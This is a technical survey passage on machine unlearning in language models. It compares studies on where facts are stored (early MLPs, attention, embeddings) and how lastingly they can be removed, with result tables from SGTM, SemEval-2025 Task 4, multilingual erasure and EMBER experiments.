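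A decisive experiment would add a relearning test to Lee and colleagues' design. It would unlearn planted facts by updating the true 10% of the parameters in one model and a different 10% in another, then retrain both models on half of the facts and test them on the other half. If it matters for durability where the facts are stored, more of them should return in the second model. Equal recovery would make it hard to defend the claim that an edit must reach the stored fact to last.

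### Confining knowledge during pretraining

The most convincing case of durable removal comes from Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a method that controls where a model stores knowledge from the start of training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For about a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched off the reserved part so that the model learned to work without it. The rest trained the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

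They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as a normally trained model. This took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology. A normally trained model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 50 steps and 13 million tokens, so reversing SGTM took about seven times as much training.

Unlike most tests of relearning speed, this one had a baseline, a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. That model also needed 350 steps, so by this measure, emptying the reserved weights was as effective as leaving those articles out.

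This is good evidence that deleting known weights can remove knowledge lastingly when the knowledge is confined to them. Location may not explain the whole sevenfold difference, though, because SGTM and RMU differ in almost every other way. SGTM also leaves the model slightly worse at general text, which might slow relearning a little. And it can't help with an ordinary model, which wasn't trained to keep biology in one place. For such a model, one would still have to find where the knowledge is stored and hope that the area is compact enough to remove.

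### Planted and natural storage

It's unclear how far these experiments apply to facts learned in ordinary training, such as that LeBron James plays basketball. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to models whose weights were all updated in training. Such models could store facts differently for several reasons.

A planted mask records which weights changed when the model learned a fact, but recall also depends on weights that didn't change. To recall an invented person's phone number, for example, the model has to join the parts of the name, and it probably does that with weights it had already learned. The weights that store a fact may therefore differ from the weights needed to recall it, even when the experimenters know exactly which ones store it. Guo and colleagues look for layers that supply the attribute, which is closer to looking for the weights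 needed for recall.

The masks also make LACUNA's models unlike ordinarily trained ones. The models could not memorize enough personal data when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, and even at 5% they memorized less than with unrestricted training. Ordinary training can store a fact in any of the weights, and Hochman and colleagues' backup paths suggest that it sometimes stores a fact more than once. An oracle's success at erasing a fact from one planted location may therefore not carry over to an ordinarily trained model, where another copy could remain.

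The oracle also benefits because Boglioni and colleagues kept the forget set and the retain set in separate weights. In a real model, the layers that look up LeBron James's sport also look up every other athlete's, quite possibly with the same neurons, so precise removal should be harder.

But planted storage could also make localization look less useful than it is. Lee and colleagues chose value vectors at random, so the planted set had no special role in the network and another random set could take its place. Natural storage probably isn't random. In a small bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues found that once the reserved weights had begun to specialize in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights. If lookup layers specialize similarly, other parts of the network might not replace them as easily. Testing this with planted facts would require confining the facts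 to one part of the network, such as a band of early MLPs, and comparing unlearning there with unlearning in a later band of the same size.

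## Whether the result holds for other models, facts and components

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated Guo and colleagues' experiment. But several teams have trained early layers in other models and on other data, and others have looked for facts outside the MLPs to test the experiment's assumption that MLP layers supply them.

### No independent rerun

There appears to be no independent rerun of the experiments, no public code for them, and no later paper that uses fact-lookup training as a baseline. Later comparisons mostly use other localization methods. *CLUE* (2025) compares its method, which looks for the circuits behind the forget and retain sets, with four of these on hazardous knowledge. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares methods such as WAGLE and MEMIT on arithmetic. Later papers probably leave out fact-lookup training partly because it needs a manual analysis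 for each new kind of fact, while most of the other methods run automatically.

The evidence for fact-lookup training therefore comes from one team. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, published the work in 2025, but peer reviewers don't normally rerun experiments. Guo and colleagues used three models and two datasets, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one model. It could still reflect a mistake in shared code or an unlucky tuning choice, and several large gaps in their October results disappeared once they tuned the learning rates.

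The three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and every fact has one short answer. Guo and colleagues chose these models over Pythia and GPT-2 partly because larger models can recall facts in more question formats. As a result, the most detailed evidence about lookup comes from models that nobody has edited this way. All three are dense models, which use every MLP weight on every token. Many of the largest open models instead split each MLP layer into "experts" and run only a few per token, so the lookup for one athlete might be in experts that another athlete's name never activates.

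### Training the early layers of OLMo

The closest test of early-MLP training comes from SemEval-2025 Task 4, a competition to unlearn sensitive content from OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The organizers had fine-tuned the models on invented creative texts, personal data about invented people, and real documents from OLMo's original training data. The public part of the data had 1,366 examples to forget and 1,414 to retain.

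A team's final score was the average of three numbers. One combined forgetting with retention, and another was accuracy on MMLU. The third measured resistance to membership inference, an attack that uses the model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. If $A$ is the chance that the attack ranks a random training text above a random new one, the score is

$$1 - 2\,|A - 0.5|$$

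This equals 1 if the attack does no better than guessing. It falls to 0 if the attack always succeeds, or if the model assigns the forgotten texts such low probability that the ranking is always reversed.

Agrawal and Huang chose layers 0 to 5 by causal tracing on 125 questions about personal data. They restored the residual stream rather than the MLP outputs, which gives weaker evidence about where the facts are stored. Restoring the stream at a name in an early layer removes the noise there, so later layers can look the fact up as usual. Still, layers 0 to 5 overlap the lookup layers that Guo and colleagues found in larger models.

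They then trained different parts of the 7B model for eight epochs, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. The original model scored 0.51 on MMLU.

| Trained part | Forget questions answered | Overlap with forget texts | Retain questions answered | Membership score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.197 | 0.391 |
| Layers 0–5 | 0.147 | 0.237 | 0.946 | 0.217 | 0.410 |
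| Attention in layers 0–5 | 0.614 | 0.542 | 0.958 | 0.005 | 0.472 |
| MLPs in layers 0–5 | 0.292 | 0.467 | 0.839 | 0.010 | 0.477 |

Agrawal and Huang conclude that training only the early MLPs is most effective. It preserved MMLU scores best and removed more answers than training only the early attention layers. But the model still answered 29% of the forget questions, and its membership score of 0.010 means the attack was almost never wrong. Training the attention layers as well halved the remaining answers. Some of that improvement may come from the larger number of trainable weights, but it is also what one would expect if early attention contributes to recall.

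Their competition entries forgot much more. The 7B entry had a combined forgetting and retention score of 0.964, but its MMLU score fell to 0.275, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Agrawal and Huang suspect overfitting, because the competition's final dataset was about twice the size of the public one. The 1B entry came second, and its MMLU score fell only from 0.27 to 0.24, but this is weak evidence about side effects because the original model was already close to guessing.

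The experiment supports training early MLPs over training the whole model, at least when less forgetting is acceptable in exchange for preserving other abilities. It doesn't show that early MLPs are better than later ones, because Agrawal and Huang didn't train an equally large set of later layers. They also didn't retrain the model to see whether the facts came back.

### Late layers and membership inference

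Another team in the same competition did compare depths. Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used a variant of RMU that pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random direction. It scales the push to the size of the original activations, which makes the method work better in later layers. They tried every group of three consecutive layers in the 16-layer 1B model. These are some of the results:

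| Layers | Forgetting and retention | Membership score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.547 | 0.062 | 0.244 | 0.284 |
| 2–4 | 0.355 | 0.401 | 0.250 | 0.336 |
| 5–7 | 0.637 | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.419 |
| 10–12 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.243 | 0.268 |
| 12–14 | 0.565 | 0.835 | 0.261 | 0.554 |
| 13–15 | 0.538 | 0.747 | 0.258 | 0.515 |

Dosajh and Sanghi conclude that facts such as phone numbers are easier to unlearn from later layers. They contrast this with hazardous knowledge, which the original RMU work removed from earlier layers. If they are right, Guo and colleagues' advice would be wrong for the kind of fact it was meant for.

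The table doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Layers 12 to 14 rank first because of their membership score, while layers 5 to 7 do best at forgetting and retention. The attack relies on the model's loss, and a late layer can change the loss directly without affecting what earlier layers look up. A model can therefore resist this attack well even if its answer is only blocked. The results also look noisy. Layers 10 to 12 scored 0.282 on forgetting and retention, but layers 9 to 11 scored 0.574 and layers 11 to 13 scored 0.582.

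The competition results suggest that the training method matters more than the depth of the edited layers. On the 1B leaderboard, Dosajh and Sanghi's entry scored 0.412 for forgetting and retention, and 0.793 for membership inference. Agrawal and Huang's early-layer entry scored 0.973 and 0.741. So an early-layer edit can also resist membership inference fairly well if training goes far enough. Dosajh and Sanghi picked their layers by trying them all, not by studying how the model recalls facts, and they didn't run a relearning test either.

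### Shallow, middle and deep layers in several languages

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) asked which layer to train so that forgetting carries over to other languages. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on translated exam questions. Then they made it forget high-school chemistry, their stand-in for hazardous knowledge, while keeping its knowledge of history and law. They used unlearning data in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and also tested the model in German, French, Hindi and Italian.

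They chose the middle layer by comparing activations across languages. In layers 8 to 23, questions with the same meaning produced relatively similar activations in every language, with little clustering by language. Within that range, they trained layer 9 for RMU and SimNPO, and layer 20 for SLUG, a method that makes a single large update to one layer. This is a mechanistic reason for choosing a layer, but it isn't based on where the model looks up an answer.

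The table shows average accuracy across the seven languages, in percent. Before unlearning, the model scored 74.9% on chemistry and 59.1% on history and law.

| Method | Shallow, chemistry | Shallow, retained | Middle, chemistry | Middle, retained | Deep, chemistry | Deep, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.0 | 21.9 | 1.3 | 54.7 | 74.0 | 59.1 |
| SLUG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 31.4 | 75.0 | 59.7 |
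| SimNPO | 0.7 | 55.3 | 0.0 | 58.6 | 68.9 | 58.1 |

The shallow layer was layer 2 or 3, and the deep one was layer 30 of 32. With RMU, training layer 2 reduced German accuracy on the retained subjects from 58% to 1%, although English accuracy was still 63%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that early layers hold basic abilities shared across languages. This would be a serious problem for fact lookup, because its layers in Llama-3-8B run from 2 to 8. But with SimNPO, training a shallow layer did almost no damage. The collapse therefore depends on the unlearning method and doesn't show that early layers are unsafe to train.

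All three methods failed at layer 30, and more completely than Guo and colleagues' account predicts. They expect a late edit to suppress the answer in the trained format but not in others. Here the model kept answering even in the languages used for unlearning. Layer 30 may be too close to the output to have enough influence, or the training may have been too weak for that layer.

The pattern was less clear in two other models. Training the chosen layer in Qwen-2.5-7B left chemistry accuracy at 15.8%, compared with 33.7% for a deep layer. In BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, chemistry accuracy fell to zero, but accuracy on the retained subjects was only 6–8% regardless of the depth of the layer trained. Qwen also had little knowledge of the retained subjects to lose.

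Li and colleagues also used the logit lens to check for knowledge inside Llama. After RMU on layers 9 and 16, the average probability of the correct chemistry answer at intermediate layers fell from 29.4% to about 1.5% in English. After RMU on layer 30, it stayed at 29.4%. They interpret the drop as genuine removal, but Deeb and Roger pointed out that readings of activations are unreliable after RMU. The unlearned model also did worse on the chemistry questions than it had before it was taught them (2% in English, compared with 12%), which looks more like disruption than removal of what it had learned. Li and colleagues didn't report a relearning test.

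Guo and colleagues tested only English prompts, so it is unclear whether editing the fact-lookup layers also removes a fact in other languages. The name "LeBron James" has different tokens in Hindi script, so the early layers might look him up through different neurons, which an edit trained on the English name could miss. Training somewhat later layers, where the two versions of his name have similar representations, might carry over better, but by then his sport may already be in the residual stream.

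The OLMo and multilingual experiments have another weakness as tests of ordinary recall, because the models learned much of the tested material in fine-tuning. *CLUE* leaves out TOFU for a related reason: teaching a model TOFU's invented facts also changes its circuits for other tasks. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) extends localized unlearning to models that process images as well as text. It uses causal tracing to select MLP layers for removing a person's identity, then checks them by transplanting weights.

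### Early attention in Qwen

Guo and colleagues left attention heads out of the lookup set. That decision may matter more in some model families than in others. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues examined 17 models, including GPT, Llama and Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Llama or Qwen. For each model, they used 100 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly and ran three tests at the last token of the subject:

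- **Restoration.** They ran causal tracing on the attention and MLP layers. Early MLPs had the largest effects in most GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, early attention had large effects too, and in some of them it had the largest.
- **Severing.** They restored the clean state but kept one module's output corrupted, then measured how much of the recovered probability disappeared.
- **Knockout.** They set the output of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 words still related to the subject. In most Qwen models, removing early attention caused a marked drop.

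The severing test gave a very different picture of Qwen from the other two. This table shows how much of the effect disappeared when the researchers severed the attention or MLP layers in which the effects were most concentrated:

| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

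Choe and colleagues trust the knockout test more, because information can bypass a severed attention layer. They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention, and suggest that people editing these models should target attention more than MLPs.

The results of all three tests also fit a possibility that Meng and colleagues raised for GPT-J, that early attention only joins the parts of a name. The MLPs would then look the person up. Restoring attention at "James" would bring back the information that the previous token was "LeBron", and knocking out that attention would prevent the lookup. Severing the MLPs would still destroy most of the effect, as it did. Choe and colleagues say the difference may come from how models split subjects into tokens. If early attention in Qwen only joins the parts of a name, training the MLPs is still a sensible choice there.

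The differences don't follow model families neatly either. Blocking early attention also clearly hurt recall in Llama-3.2-3B, while Llama-3.1-8B relied mainly on early MLPs. Guo and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, so the MLP assumption is probably reasonable for that model. Choe and colleagues didn't test any Gemma models, and they measured recall without unlearning anything. Repeating the athlete task on a Qwen model, editing early MLPs, early attention and both in separate runs, would show which choice produces a lasting edit.

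### Facts in the token embeddings

Even before the first layer, the embedding of a rare token such as "LeBron" may contain some information about the subject. Training only the MLPs doesn't change the embeddings.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tested how much this matters for unlearning whole topics, such as Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis. Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings of relevant tokens into shared directions. Each direction $z_i$ may apply to only 1% of the tokens, and $Y_{i,t}$ is its strength in token $t$. EMBER then finds the set $F$ of directions that are much stronger in words specific to the topic than in neutral words, and subtracts them:

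$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

Here $e_t$ is the token's embedding and $\delta$ sets the strength of the edit. For any one topic, EMBER changes at most 174 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.14% of its vocabulary.

This small edit reduced Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the topic from 84.4% to 45.8%, even though it left the MLPs unchanged. Adding random noise of similar size to the same embeddings reduced accuracy only to 76.9%, so the direction of the edit matters, not just which tokens it affects.

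Suslik and colleagues then combined EMBER with existing methods and fine-tuned the unlearned models on a few paragraphs about the topic. The table shows average accuracy over 18 topics after this retraining. CRISP trains a model to suppress features associated with the topic.

| Method | Llama, alone | Llama, with EMBER | Gemma-2-2B, alone | Gemma-2-2B, with EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 70% | 47% | 56% | 47% |
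| CRISP | 76% | 52% | 55% | 42% |

The RMU results on Llama give the clearest comparison because accuracy before retraining was almost the same with EMBER (22.2%) as without it (22.8%). Editing the embeddings therefore made the unlearning harder to reverse without much changing its initial effect. But the 47% accuracy after retraining is still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

The lowest relearned accuracy for Llama, 35%, came from combining EMBER with a new MLP method that removes topic-related directions from the weights. The difference between this and the 70–76% for the older methods therefore combines the effects of editing the embeddings and changing the MLP method. Adding EMBER to the older methods lowered their relearned accuracy by about a third, which is a better estimate of the effect of the embedding edits.

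These results could arise because the embeddings mainly help the model recognize the topic, even if they don't store the facts. After EMBER and the new MLP method had removed Harry Potter from Gemma, the model still answered a question about Prince Harry, but it asked for more context when the question was about the main character in *Harry Potter*. The early MLPs might still store the answer but never receive the input that triggers the lookup. Whether or not the embeddings store the facts, an edit that ignores them leaves something in place that makes relearning easier.

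How far this applies to athletes is uncertain, because changing the embeddings of common tokens such as "Michael" and "Jordan" could affect many other people. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings may be poor targets for very narrow or rare concepts. Their edits also cover only English tokens. If a model uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, as Gemma does, someone with the weights could undo the edits by copying the unedited output matrix back to the input.

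Nobody has combined EMBER with fact-lookup training. A natural test would be to edit the lookup MLPs, both alone and together with the name's embeddings, and then run the relearning test on athletes with distinctive names and athletes with common ones.

### Longer texts, skills and open-ended questions

Even if the MLP assumption holds, the fact-lookup approach is hard to apply to much of what developers want to remove, because probes need a few fixed categories and path patching needs one right answer to compare with a wrong one, at one position in the text.

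Questions with many right answers don't fit this setup. If someone asks for a famous basketball player, "LeBron James" is one of hundreds of good replies. The model also has to recall in the other direction, from "basketball" to a name, and an edit trained on prompts that begin with his name might leave that ability intact. All of Guo and colleagues' tests on athletes name the athlete in the question, so they couldn't detect this.

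To trace the knowledge in a paragraph, an experimenter would have to decide which of several hundred tokens carry it. Later tokens also depend on earlier ones. Once the model has written "basketball", attention heads can copy the word from the text, so patching would find the copying heads as well as the original source. A memorized passage may not have a subject, since a few ordinary words can be enough to trigger the next sentence. Agrawal and Huang avoided these problems by tracing only short questions about personal data and then training the same layers on all the competition's material. With its MLPs edited, the model still reproduced a good deal of the text it was trained to forget, although this overlap with the original is hard to compare with accuracy on questions because unrelated texts also share some words.

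Hazardous skills are harder still, because finding a weakness in a program, for example, takes both many facts and the ability to combine them over many steps. Removing some of the facts might disable the skill, just as someone who doesn't know a programming language's syntax can't write code in it. But a capable model could work out a missing fact from others or read it in a document. Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge provide one right answer to trace, but if that answer is the letter "C", patching may mostly find the components that choose between letters.

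The number of facts matters too. Guo and colleagues edited at most 64 separate facts at a time, and the lookup set for 16 CounterFact facts already contained over a billion parameters. A set that covered thousands of unrelated facts might include most of the MLPs in the first half of the model. Finding the lookup layers would then offer little advantage over simply training the early MLPs.
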